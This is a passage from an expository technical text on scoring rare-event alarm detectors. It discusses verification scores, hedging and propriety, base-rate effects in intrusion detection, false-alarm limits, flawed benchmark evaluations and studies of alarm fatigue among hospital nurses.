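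They then apply the scores to avalanche forecasts for Switzerland and Scotland that other researchers had published in 2004. The method looks up the past days most similar to the present one and forecasts an avalanche if at least k of them had avalanches, so k serves as the firing threshold. J is highest at k = 2 for the Swiss data and k = 3 for the Scottish data. The Heidke score is highest at 3 and 5. This is the direction one would expect, because the argument used above for F1 gives Heidke a best threshold of

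base rate + (0.5 − base rate) × best Heidke score

which is above the base rate for any informative detector. In the Swiss data at least 70% of avalanche forecasts were false at every value of k. Ebert and Milne concede that J encourages more over-forecasting than Heidke does, and call this a feature and not a defect.

Ebert and Milne's argument is weaker because J sets the weight of a miss from the event's base rate alone, regardless of the harm a miss does. A rare nuisance gets the same weight as an equally rare catastrophe. If avalanches became half as common but each stayed just as deadly, J would count a miss about twice as heavily relative to a false alarm. Ebert and Milne accept that this weighting would become a liability for severe events that are common. When an event is both rare and severe, J is right to weight misses more heavily than false alarms, but nothing in the formula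 matches that weight to the harm.

### Hedging, propriety and consistency

Weather forecasters call adjusting a forecast to improve its score *hedging*. Murphy and Epstein defined it in 1967 as issuing a forecast that differs from what the forecaster believes. Wilson and Ebert, in a note on the term, give the example of someone who believes an event has a 50% chance but announces 20% to improve a verification score. For a detector, the probability it computes can stand in for the belief, and whoever sets the detector to report something else is hedging.

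In *Playing the score*, Jolliffe notes that that 1967 paper states both that forecasters should not hedge and that forecasters evaluated by a score can be expected to hedge to get the best result. Both statements are plausible, and he reconciles them by restricting the choice to scores on which hedging brings no gain. Three properties are supposed to identify such scores, although Jolliffe (2008) admits in *The impenetrable hedge* that none of them is fully understood.

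The first is *propriety*, which applies to forecasts that state a probability. A score is proper if forecasters get their best expected result by reporting exactly what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report does worse. The best-known proper score is the *Brier score*, the average of

(reported probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports r expects a penalty of

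(1 − q)r² + q(1 − r)² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

The first term on the right does not depend on the report, and the second is zero only when r equals q, so an honest report gives the best expected score.

If the penalty is the distance between the reported probability and the outcome, rather than the square of that distance, a forecaster can expect a lower penalty by misreporting their belief. Someone who believes the probability is 30% expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 30% and 0.30 for reporting 0%. Whenever the belief is below one half, the best report is zero, so on rare events this linear score favours silence, just as accuracy does.

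*Consistency* is the counterpart for yes/no forecasts. It assumes that the forecaster has a probability in mind and turns it into a yes or a no by a stated rule, such as "forecast the event if its probability is above 50%". A score is consistent with a rule if following the rule gives the best expected score. Accuracy is consistent with the 50% rule, and J with "fire above the base rate". Jolliffe wonders whether to reverse the definition and ask which rule fits a given score. That question is more practical for someone who has already chosen a score, and the thresholds derived above answer it. Wilson and Ebert point out that for some scores the best threshold depends on the value of the score itself, which makes it hard to state in advance. This is true of F1 and Heidke.

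### The case for equitability

The third property is *equitability*, which J has and the product score lacks. Gandin and Murphy defined it formally in 1992. Hogan, Ferro and colleagues (2010), in *Equitability Revisited*, separate their definition into two requirements:

1. All random forecasters, including those who always give the same forecast, get the same expected score.
2. The score is a sum of fixed points for each hit, false alarm, miss and correct silence, where the points may depend on the base rate but not on anything else in the results.

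How a score treats imaginary random forecasters affects how it ranks real ones. Hogan and colleagues consider two random forecasters, one who forecasts the event on 10% of occasions and another who does so on 90%. If a score gives the second a higher expected value, a real forecaster who also says yes 10% of the time, and has a little skill, will score above the first but may score below the second. The score would then rank chance above skill, and this forecaster could score higher by ignoring meteorology and saying yes at random more often. The product score has this fault, since it gave the coin a higher score than the cautious detector.

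The two requirements leave almost no choice of score. Let each hit earn A points, each false alarm B, each miss C and each correct silence D, averaged over all cases, and let skill-free forecasts score zero. A forecaster who always says yes has only hits and false alarms, so pA + (1 − p)B = 0. One who always says no has only misses and correct silences, so pC + (1 − p)D = 0. If perfect forecasts are to score 1, then pA + (1 − p)D = 1. Because the number of events is fixed, we can move points between the four outcomes without changing any total score, so we can set C and D to zero. That leaves A = 1 / p and B = −1 / (1 − p), and the score is J. Gandin and Murphy found no other score that meets the requirements, apart from versions of J with a different scale or starting point.

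The over-firing follows from the same equations. An alarm on a case with probability s earns s / p − (1 − s) / (1 − p) points on average, which is zero when s equals the base rate, p. If the points are fixed in advance and always firing must tie with never firing, then firing on a case of average probability must earn zero points on average. Under Gandin and Murphy's definition, any score that gives never firing no more points than always firing therefore sets the firing threshold at the base rate.

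Hogan and colleagues would drop the second requirement because they find it much harder to justify than the first. They suggest that Gandin and Murphy may have included it only to make the mathematics manageable. Without it, the Heidke skill score also qualifies as equitable, and its best threshold is above the base rate. Dropping the requirement seems to be the better solution for alarm detectors, though the best threshold then depends again on how good the detector is.

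Equitability does not prevent all hedging. Turning a random share of silences into alarms reduces J by the same share, so a detector that fires at random on a fifth of the cases it had passed over sees its J fall from, say, 0.5 to 0.4. But a forecaster who would say yes only above 50% can raise J by also saying yes to the likeliest of the remaining cases, down to the base rate. Jolliffe conjectures in his slides that equitability rules out hedging of yes/no forecasts altogether, though he asks whether random switching is the only way to depart from one's beliefs, and this example shows that it is not. Hogan and colleagues claim only that an equitable score may be harder to hedge.

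#### The "equitable threat score"

Despite its name, the "equitable threat score" that meteorologists widely use is not equitable, as Hogan and colleagues show by working through every possible result in very small samples. The score is Gilbert's correction for lucky hits. It subtracts the number of hits expected by chance from the actual hits, then divides the result by the total of hits, misses and false alarms minus that same number.

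In one example, two of four cases are events, and a forecaster picks two of the four at random. The forecaster finds both events with probability 1/6 and scores 1, finds one with probability 2/3 and scores 0, or finds neither with probability 1/6 and scores −1/3. The average score is 1/9, whereas always or never forecasting the event scores 0. The random forecaster averages above zero because the score is not a linear function of the number of hits, so finding both events raises it more than finding neither lowers it.

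The fault is mostly harmless here. The expected score of a random forecaster drops below 0.01 once there are more than about 30 cases, and on data like Finley's it is 0.0001. But other scores need far larger samples to make the fault negligible. One is a skill score based on the odds ratio, which Stephenson (2000) proposed in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* as less sensitive to hedging than earlier scores. Hogan and colleagues calculate that random forecasters who say yes as often as events occur would average about −0.5 on it with a 2% base rate and 1,000 cases, and that the bias becomes negligible only beyond 25,000 cases. A forecaster with slight skill could average below zero and score better by always, or nearly always, saying yes.

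Their correction subtracts the score that random forecasts would get at the same firing rate, then rescales the result so that perfect forecasts still score 1. It also works on the product score. On a large test set with 2% events, it lowers the coin-flip detector's score from 0.25 to zero and leaves the cautious detector at about 0.19.

### Why a proper score cannot be equitable

*Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, by Jolliffe and Stephenson, shows that no score in a large class can both reward honest reporting of probabilities and give zero to every forecast made without skill.

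Their proof assumes that the score is an average of separate penalties, one for each case, and that each penalty depends only on the probability reported for that case and on what happened. Write L₁(r) for the penalty for reporting r when the event occurs and L₀(r) for the penalty when it does not. A forecaster who believes q and reports r then expects a penalty of

(1 − q)L₀(r) + qL₁(r)

If the score is proper, this must be lowest at r = q, whatever q is. At the lowest point the slope is zero, so the slopes of the two penalty curves must satisfy

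slope of L₀ / slope of L₁ = −r / (1 − r)

at every r. The ratio therefore has to change as the reported probability changes.

Now suppose a forecaster without skill reports the same r for every case in a stream with base rate p. The average penalty in the long run is

(1 − p)L₀(r) + pL₁(r)

If the score is equitable, this must be the same for all values of r, so its slope must be zero everywhere, and

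slope of L₀ / slope of L₁ = −p / (1 − p)

This ratio is a fixed number. The two conditions agree only at r = p, but a score has to meet both at every r, and only a score that ignored the forecast could do that.

We can see without the slopes that a score cannot be both strictly proper and equitable. A forecaster who knows only that 2% of cases are events should report 2% for every case. A strictly proper score must give that report a better expected score than any other constant report, but an equitable score must give all constant reports the same expected score.

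The assumption about separate penalties excludes some commonly used scores, in particular those that divide by a reference value calculated from the same data. Jolliffe and Stephenson suspect that the conflict extends to these scores, but they have not proved it. They consider propriety more fundamental than equitability, which they see as largely irrelevant for probability forecasts but still highly relevant for yes/no forecasts.

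### Reporting a probability instead of an alarm

Jolliffe quotes Murphy as arguing in 1978 that the wish to eliminate hedging should encourage forecasters to state probabilities. The same advice would suit many detectors. A detector could report a probability of 4% and leave users to decide whether that is enough for an alarm, based on how harmful a miss and a false alarm would be for them. A proper score can evaluate the reported probability. Two hospitals could then share the detector but set different thresholds, rather than both using the one implied by J or F1.

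The first drawback of the raw Brier score is that no fixed value marks a forecast with no skill, so the score can mislead when events are rare. In Finley's data, giving every district a 1.8% chance of a tornado every time would have produced a Brier score of 0.0179. That looks excellent on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible, but the forecast required no meteorology. The usual remedy is the *Brier skill score*, which is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to that of a reference forecast, here the constant base rate.

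| Forecast | Brier score | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0.0182 | −0.02 |
| Always 1.8% | 0.0179 | 0 |
| Finley, with yes as 100% and no as 0% | 0.0339 | −0.90 |
| Finley, with yes as 28% and no as 0.9% | 0.0153 | 0.14 |

The third row shows why alarms should not be scored as if they were probabilities. When yes/no answers are read as 100% or 0%, the Brier score equals the share of wrong answers, so Finley again scores worse than someone who never forecasts a tornado. The fourth row uses the same forecasts but replaces "yes" and "no" with the frequencies at which tornadoes followed them. Finley could not have known these frequencies exactly in advance, but they show how much information his forecasts contained. His skill is now positive and, to three decimals, matches Doolittle's measure at 0.142.

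A skill score depends heavily on the reference forecast. Compared with random yes/no forecasts made at Finley's own rate, the forecasts in the third row have a skill of 0.36, which is their Heidke score, instead of −0.90. Because no proper score in this class treats all unskilled forecasts alike, Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest that a claim of skill should require beating the best unskilled forecast. Under the Brier score, the best unskilled forecast in the long run is the constant base rate. They also warn that if the base rate comes from the same sample as the forecasts, the skill score is no longer, strictly speaking, a proper score, though the difference disappears as the sample grows.

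Reporting accurate probabilities is also harder than choosing the best cases for an alarm, which only requires putting them in the right order. *Optimizing F-measure* proves for F1 and its relatives that any ranking that follows the true probabilities is good enough. A proper score also penalises a detector whose ranking is right but whose numbers are wrong, as in the third row of the table. These numbers are hard to check for rare events, since true probabilities of 1% and 1.5% differ by only five events in 1,000 cases on average.

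Someone still has to decide whether to act. Ebert and Milne describe a 40-kilometre stretch of the Trans-Canada Highway at Rogers Pass, below more than 130 avalanche paths, where the road is either open or closed. They also quote avalanche forecasters who say they seldom work with probabilities because they have little time and often too little data. Another reason is that a 1% chance may count as likely for a single slope, while 10% counts as unlikely for a whole region. Giving such users a probability could leave the choice of threshold to people with less time to think about it.

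For most detectors, it is probably better to compute probabilities, test them with a proper score against the base-rate forecast, and let whoever bears the consequences choose the threshold. If the product is a siren or a pager alert with a built-in threshold, its developers also need to publish recall and the false-alarm rate at that threshold, because a good Brier skill score does not show how often the alarm will sound.

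## Rare events and the false-alarm rate an alarm system needs

A detector's recall, its false-alarm rate, and how common the event is where the detector will be used together determine what share of its alarms will be true. When events are very rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate looks tiny. The best-known demonstration comes from computer security, where a detector may search a million log entries a day for the few that an intruder left.

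### How precision depends on the base rate

In a stream of N cases with base rate p, there are pN real events and (1 − p)N clean inputs. Multiplying the first number by recall gives the hits, and multiplying the second by the false-alarm rate gives the false alarms. Precision is the hits divided by all alarms, so N cancels:

precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)

This is Bayes' theorem applied to alarms. It is easier to use in the form of odds:

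precision / (1 − precision) = p / (1 − p) × recall / false-alarm rate

The left side is the number of true alarms for each false one. On the right, p / (1 − p) is the odds of an event before any alarm, and recall divided by the false-alarm rate is the factor by which an alarm multiplies those odds. In Finley's data the odds of a tornado were about 1 to 54, and his tornado forecasts multiplied them by 21. The result, 21 to 54, matches his ratio of 28 hits to 72 false alarms.

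*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) introduces the problem with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. Suppose one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 100 are sick, and 99 of them test positive. The other 999,900 are healthy, but 9,999 of them also test positive. Someone with a positive result therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick. Ignoring the rarity of the disease when interpreting the result is known as the base-rate fallacy.

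### Axelsson's intrusion detector

Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably has other duties. It produces a million audit records a day. He assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 20 records in a million, or 2 in 100,000. He treats every ten records as one event for the detector to judge, which makes 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions.

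| Recall | False-alarm rate | Hits per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.4 | 1 | 58% |
| 1.0 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 100 | 2% |
| 0.7 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.4 | 100 | 1.4% |

Raising recall from 0.7 to 1.0 improves precision by less than nine percentage points, but raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces precision to almost zero. Axelsson concludes that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector and that it has to be around 1 in 100,000, which he calls "perhaps unattainably low". He expected a security officer to stop responding well before precision fell to 2%, but that assumption about people needs separate evidence.

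The two detectors with a recall of 0.7 show what a score misses if it is calculated from recall and specificity alone.

| Score | False-alarm rate 1 in 100,000 | False-alarm rate 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Youden's J | 0.700 | 0.699 |
| Product score | 0.700 | 0.699 |
| F1 | 0.636 | 0.027 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.639 | 0.098 |
| Precision | 0.583 | 0.014 |

J barely changes because the 99 extra false alarms are spread over 99,998 clean events. Each detector would also have the same J on a test set that was half intrusions, but its precision there would be above 99.8%. A J of 0.70 is therefore not enough to tell whether most alarms will be true or nearly all false.

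The journal version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, compares Axelsson's requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, including all those that looked for unusual behaviour rather than known attack patterns. A few others came close to the target. Axelsson was cautious about the good results from a large test run for DARPA, the US defence research agency. The attacks in that test differed from those in the training data, but he suspected that the harmless background traffic was much the same in both, in which case a detector trained on it should raise few false alarms.

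### Objections to the calculation

The most obvious objection is that Axelsson assumed the base rate. He calls his probabilities subjective and says future work should measure them. The assumption greatly affects precision. With a recall of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, precision is 12% if intrusions are ten times rarer than he assumed, and 93% if they are ten times more common.

In the odds formula, the base rate multiplies every detector's odds by the same factor, so it does not affect which of two detectors has the higher precision. An evaluator who does not know the base rate can still rank detectors by recall divided by false-alarm rate, but cannot tell whether any of them is good enough. This ratio cannot replace a score, because it can be very high for a detector that almost never fires.

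Deciding what to count as a case is harder. Axelsson admits that he "somewhat skirted the issue" by declaring ten audit records to be one unit. If the detector judged each record separately, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce ten false alarms a day instead of one. If the same activity were instead counted as 1,000 user sessions, two of them intrusions, one false alarm a day would be a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 1,000. That rate gave very low precision in the table, but here the security officer would receive the same alarms as before, and 58% of them would still be true.

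Using days as the unit makes the rates meaningless for this installation. It has two intrusions every day, so there are no clean days from which to compute a false-alarm rate. A detector that fired once a day at a random moment would have perfect recall and precision.

Axelsson's figure of 1 in 100,000 therefore applies only to the unit he used. He also recommends judging false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects to detect, rather than the number of false alarms that could occur. This advice applies more widely, because one false alarm for every 1.4 detected intrusions means the same to the security officer whether the developers count events or sessions.

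The calculation also assumes that somebody judges each alarm on its own. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* studies the alternative of waiting for further signals before acting on one. With a recall of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, each alarm multiplies the odds of an intrusion by 700. One alarm raises the probability of an intrusion to 1.4%, and two independent alarms about the same user would raise it to 91%. In practice, false alarms are unlikely to be independent, because harmless behaviour that sets off a detector once may well do so again. Waiting also gives a real intruder more time.

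### Setting a limit on false alarms

An evaluator can fix the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and score each detector by its recall at or below that limit, rather than combining the two rates in one formula. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) explains the parallel with hypothesis testing, in which a researcher fixes the chance of wrongly rejecting a hypothesis, then looks for the test that is least likely to miss a real effect.

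The limit also determines the firing threshold, which should be as low as the limit allows. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for data in which one class is rare, notes that this approach, unlike methods that weight errors by cost, does not require knowing the costs of the two errors.

A silent detector always meets the limit, but its recall is zero, so it scores zero. A detector that fires at random as often as the limit allows has an expected recall equal to the limit, which is 0.00001 if the limit is 1 in 100,000. Unlike the product score, this score gives random firing almost no credit.

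The limit itself can come from the precision that users want. Rearranging the odds formula for a wanted precision of v gives

false-alarm rate ≤ recall × p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v

For a detector with a recall of 0.7 at Axelsson's installation, the limits are as follows.

| Wanted precision | Highest false-alarm rate | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 7,900 | 12.6 |
| 50% | 1 in 71,000 | 1.4 |
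| 90% | 1 in 643,000 | 0.16 |

Recall appears in the formula because a detector that finds fewer intrusions must also raise fewer false alarms to keep the same precision. *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon, 2006) shows this on the ROC plot, where all points with the same precision lie on a straight line through the bottom left corner. A fixed limit on the false-alarm rate is a vertical line, so it does not guarantee a particular precision. At a limit of 1 in 71,000, a detector with a recall of 0.7 has a precision of 50%, but one with a recall of 0.07 has a precision of 9%.

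A fixed limit on the false-alarm rate also lets a small difference in that rate decide whether a detector passes, regardless of recall. Suppose the limit is 1 in 100,000. A detector with a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 1.1 in 100,000 fails, while one with a recall of 0.2 and a rate of 0.9 in 100,000 passes. At Axelsson's base rate, the detector that fails has a precision of 62% and the one that passes has 31%. A detector that meets the limit also gets no reward for lowering its false-alarm rate further.

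Raising the first detector's threshold slightly would usually solve the problem. If it has no adjustable threshold, the evaluator can calculate the effect of dropping one alarm in eleven at random. The false-alarm rate would fall to the limit, and recall would fall only to 0.82. Axelsson describes such random mixing as a sanity check for comparing detectors, though he does not recommend building one that way. Scoring a detector after this adjustment seems fairer than giving it no credit.

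Evaluators can also limit misses. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, give the example of cancer diagnosis, where the error to control is telling a cancer patient that they are healthy. Evaluators then set a required recall and score the detectors that reach it by their false-alarm rate. A detector that never fires fails the requirement, and one that always fires meets it but gets the worst possible score.

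### Thresholds that meet the limit only on the test set

A detector that stays within the false-alarm limit on a sample of clean inputs may exceed it in use. Tong and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each, half of them events. For each set, they chose the lowest threshold that kept the sample false-alarm rate at or below 5%. Only about half of the thresholds kept the true rate below 5%. Choosing the threshold by cross-validation, which averages the rate over several parts of the data, did no better.

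The lowest permitted threshold leaves no margin for sampling error. That error is about as likely to make the estimated false-alarm rate too low as too high, and whenever the estimate is too low, the chosen threshold is too low as well.

Their remedy is to set aside n clean inputs that played no part in training the detector, sort their scores from lowest to highest, and use the k-th score as the threshold. If the limit is α, the probability that the true false-alarm rate exceeds it is at most the sum of

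(n choose j) × (1 − α)ʲ × αⁿ⁻ʲ

over all j from k to n. The evaluator picks the smallest k for which this sum is below a chosen risk, such as 5%. With 1,000 clean inputs and a limit of 5%, the simple method allows 50 false alarms in the sample, while this one allows 38. The cost is some recall, and very low limits require a great many clean inputs.

Using the test set's labels to make choices about a detector also makes its scores too optimistic. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, audited nine published implementations of provenance-based intrusion detectors, which represent the processes, files and network connections on a computer as a graph and fire on suspicious nodes. In four of the nine, they found code that used the attack labels of the test data to select the model or the threshold. For one of the four, MAGIC's own paper describes a threshold based on the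 false-alarm rate on harmless data, but the released code sets the threshold to reach a target recall on the test set.

Moon and colleagues measured the effect of one such choice, picking the best of seven versions of a model saved during training. They scored detectors by attack detection precision, which is the share of attack campaigns detected at each level of precision, averaged over all levels. Using the last saved version instead of the one that did best on the test labels lowered this score by 0.16 to 0.33 across four configurations with 40 trained models each. The ranking of the detectors did not change, so the inflated scores would have misled someone judging whether a detector was good enough more than someone choosing between detectors.

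Some detectors have a false-alarm rate that nobody chose, because the amount of validation data sets it. A common rule is to fire on any node that scores above the highest score in a period of harmless validation data. If the harmless validation and test scores come from the same distribution, each harmless test node exceeds that maximum with probability 1 / (n + 1), where n is the number of validation nodes. When Moon and colleagues kept only part of one day's validation data for a trained model, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464, although the model and its test scores did not change.

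### Intrusion-detection scores that include the base rate

Gu, Fogla and colleagues, in *Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability*, wanted a single score that reflects recall, the false-alarm rate and the base rate without anyone having to estimate costs. Their score, C_ID, is the share of the uncertainty about the cases that the detector removes. Information theory measures the uncertainty of an event with probability q as

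H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

which is zero when q is 0 or 1 and highest when it is one half. Before the detector reports, the uncertainty about each case is H(p). Afterwards it is H(precision) for a case with an alarm and H(u) for a case without one, where u is the share of silences that are misses. If the detector fires on a share b of all cases, then

C_ID = (H(p) − b × H(precision) − (1 − b) × H(u)) / H(p)

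A detector that never fires gives the user no information, so every case keeps its original probability p and C_ID is zero. A detector that always fires also scores zero, as does one that fires at random if the test set is large. C_ID is positive for any detector that carries information, so it meets both the credit demand and the ranking demand.

Gu and colleagues define C_ID as 1 for any test set without events. This is worse than the similar convention for F1, because even a detector that fires on every clean input scores 1.

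C_ID separates Axelsson's two detectors, but by less than one might hope. With a recall of 0.7 and the base rate of 2 in 100,000, C_ID is 0.60 for the first detector, which has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and 0.36 for the second, which has a rate of 1 in 1,000. The second detector scores more than half as much as the first despite giving 70 false alarms for every hit. An alarm from it raises the probability of an intrusion from 0.002% to 1.4%, which is a lot of information in the information-theoretic sense, even though the alarm is almost certainly false.

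The same problem affects a comparison by Gu and colleagues, who inserted attacks into about six hours of web traffic from a university network. PAYL, which looks for unusual patterns of bytes, had a recall of 10.6% and a false-alarm rate of about 7 in 10,000. Snort, which looks for known attack patterns, had a recall of 1.2% on attacks from a tool meant to evade it, and a false-alarm rate of about 7 in 10 million. C_ID was 0.033 for PAYL and 0.008 for Snort, so Gu and colleagues judged PAYL the better detector.

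About 1 packet in 100,000 in that test was an attack packet. At that base rate, PAYL's figures work out to about 650 false alarms for each hit, and Snort's to fewer than six. PAYL found nine times as many attack packets as Snort but raised about a thousand times as many false alarms. Neither detector did well, but few people who had to answer the alarms would say PAYL did better.

Cárdenas and colleagues explain this preference by proving that maximising C_ID is the same as minimising an average cost, with costs that follow from the detector's own results. For one detector from a 1998 DARPA test, the costs they calculate at the threshold with the highest C_ID make a miss about 59 times as bad as a false alarm. C_ID therefore contains a cost ratio that users cannot see and did not choose, although Gu and colleagues had presented it as an objective complement to cost ratios that people choose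 subjectively.

Cárdenas and colleagues propose instead a graph called the intrusion detector operating characteristic, which plots recall against precision, with a separate curve for each plausible base rate. They leave out the share of silences that are correct because it hardly varies when events are rare, and few people could say whether 0.9998 is much better than 0.99975. They also warn against judging a detector by precision alone, since precision is highest as the false-alarm rate approaches zero, even if recall approaches zero too. Plotting recall as well makes a nearly silent detector easy to recognise.

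The graph also allows for an opponent, who can attack less often, disguise some attacks and send harmless traffic that sets off alarms. If Axelsson's better detector faces half as many intrusions as expected, misses a tenth of those it would have caught, and has twice the false-alarm rate, its precision falls from 58% to 24%. A point on the graph shows users the two quantities they are most likely to notice, though it does not give a ranking. The spread of the curves shows how much the results depend on the guessed base rate.

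### What evaluations published in 2026 report

Recent studies of intrusion detection often report several rates. *VPID* (2026), which describes a system for company networks, gives precision, recall, F1 and the false-alarm rate. *A Comparative Study of Recent Advances in Internet of Intrusion Detection Things* (2026) adds accuracy and specificity, though specificity is just one minus the false-alarm rate. Such a list is more useful than a single score, but the precision applies only to the mix of attacks and normal activity in the test.

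*VPID* reports a precision of 94.5% for attack detection. If half the test traffic had been attacks, the detector's recall would be about 17 times its false-alarm rate, and its precision at Axelsson's base rate would be 0.03%.

*HIDBench* (2026) tests large language models as detectors of intrusions on individual computers, and reports precision, the false-alarm rate and the Matthews correlation. Average precision was lower on a newer collection of DARPA recordings than on an older one, falling from 0.839 to 0.237 on one group of data and from 0.781 to 0.071 on another. Precision also falls when attacks make up a smaller share of the data, so the drop alone does not show that the models got worse at telling attacks from harmless activity. One model reached a false-alarm rate of 1.4% on a third group, which would mean about 1,400 false alarms a day among Axelsson's 100,000 events.

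Even a reported precision may not describe the alarms that users would see. Moon and colleagues reexamined 994 alarms from ThreaTrace, one of the provenance-based detectors. ThreaTrace's evaluation counts labelled nodes near an alarm as detected and ignores false alarms near a labelled node, which gives a precision of 93.8%. Only seven of the alarms were actually on labelled nodes, a precision of 0.7%. Labelled nodes made up 3.6% of all nodes, so random alarms would be expected to do better by this strict count.

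Another research group's list labels 46 of the same 357,173 nodes as attacks, while ThreaTrace's list labels 12,852, so the base rate differs by a factor of almost 280. MAGIC's alarms are the same under both lists, but its precision falls from 0.944 with the longer list to below 0.001 with the shorter one. Moon and colleagues attribute much of that fall to the base rate and do not say which list is right. They also note that precision is undefined for a model that raises no alarms, so averaging precision over several trained models leaves out any that never fire.

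*How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026) evaluated five provenance-based detectors in industrial settings and found that they detected real attacks poorly and raised many false alarms as harmless activity changed. In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) found that several systems raised an alarm for an attack without identifying enough of the processes involved for anyone to investigate it. A detection counted in the score may therefore be less useful than it seems.

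*Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) argues that the false-alarm rate and recall must come from the same detector, threshold and test set, because a lower false-alarm rate may only mean that the detector misses more attacks. It audits published studies of intrusion detectors based on quantum machine learning to determine how far readers can recover such pairs of figures.

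Anyone who knows a detector's detection rate and false-alarm rate can calculate its precision for their own base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), on defences against deceptive calls and similar attacks, recommends that researchers report precision over a plausible range of base rates. In its example, a defence with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% has a precision of 47.4% when one interaction in a thousand is an attack. It also suggests running the checks only when the stakes are high, such as before a large money transfer. If attacks are more common at those points, precision rises without any improvement in the detector, but attacks elsewhere go unchecked.

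## How people respond when most alarms are false

Axelsson assumed that a security officer would stop responding to alarms well before precision fell to 2%. Most of the evidence on whether people behave this way comes from hospitals, where heart monitors, ventilators and record systems all raise alarms. People who face many alarms, most of them false or useless, may answer them more slowly or not at all. Researchers call this *alarm fatigue*.

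### Alarms at the bedside

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms, of which 381,560 were audible. That is 187 audible alarms a day for each occupied bed, or one about every eight minutes.

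Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm against the recorded signals and judged 88.8% of them false, a precision of about 11%. One patient with weak heart signals in most of the leads accounted for 45% of the checked alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

Some correct alarms were also of little use. One patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Nobody had adjusted the default settings, so the monitor kept signalling a condition that was already known. Drew and colleagues counted 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, excluding a patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds, the length at which guidelines call for treatment.

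Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not record how nurses responded to them. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours in 2012 and 2013. They called an alarm actionable if it was correct about the patient's state and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. Only 12.9% of the alarms for clinical conditions in intensive care were actionable, and 1.0% on a general ward. In intensive care, 75.6% of these alarms were correct about the patient's state, so perfect sensors would have removed only about a quarter of them. Most of the rest were correct but needed no response.

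The researchers then measured how long nurses took to reach potentially critical alarms when no clinician was in the room. They grouped these alarms by how many nonactionable alarms the same child had set off in the previous two hours. The times below are in minutes.

| Earlier nonactionable alarms | Intensive care, modelled | Intensive care, observed median | Ward, modelled | Ward, observed median |
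|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 7.7 | 9.8 |
| 30–79 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 16.0 | 15.6 | 8.3 |

The modelled response times triple in intensive care and double on the ward. The observed medians follow this pattern less closely, since the ward's busiest group has the shortest median. That group's slowdown is in its late responses, as nurses took 57.6 minutes to reach three quarters of its alarms, compared with 17.8 minutes in the quietest group.

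The busiest groups were small, with 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, and their modelled times did not differ significantly from those of the middle groups. The sample was also too small to adjust for workload or for how ill each child was. Bonafide and colleagues say only that alarm fatigue could explain the pattern.

A later study at the same hospital covered 38 nurses, 100 children and 551 hours of video. According to the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review, only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. But Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports an average response to actionable alarms of under one minute. The nurses seem to have been good at guessing which alarms mattered, so a slow overall response time does not mean that emergencies wait as long.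 The comparison may overstate their skill somewhat, because if an alarm counts as actionable when it leads to treatment, as in the earlier study, a nurse who arrives quickly may treat a problem that would have passed before a slower nurse got there.

Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, measured how often nurses responded. Cameras monitored the doors of ten infants' rooms in a Dutch neonatal intensive care unit for 2,369 hours. When no nurse was already in the room, one entered within 90 seconds for 26% of critical alarms. But the median low-oxygen alarm lasted only 10 seconds, so many alarms stopped before anyone could have arrived, and nurses could also check alarms on handheld devices.

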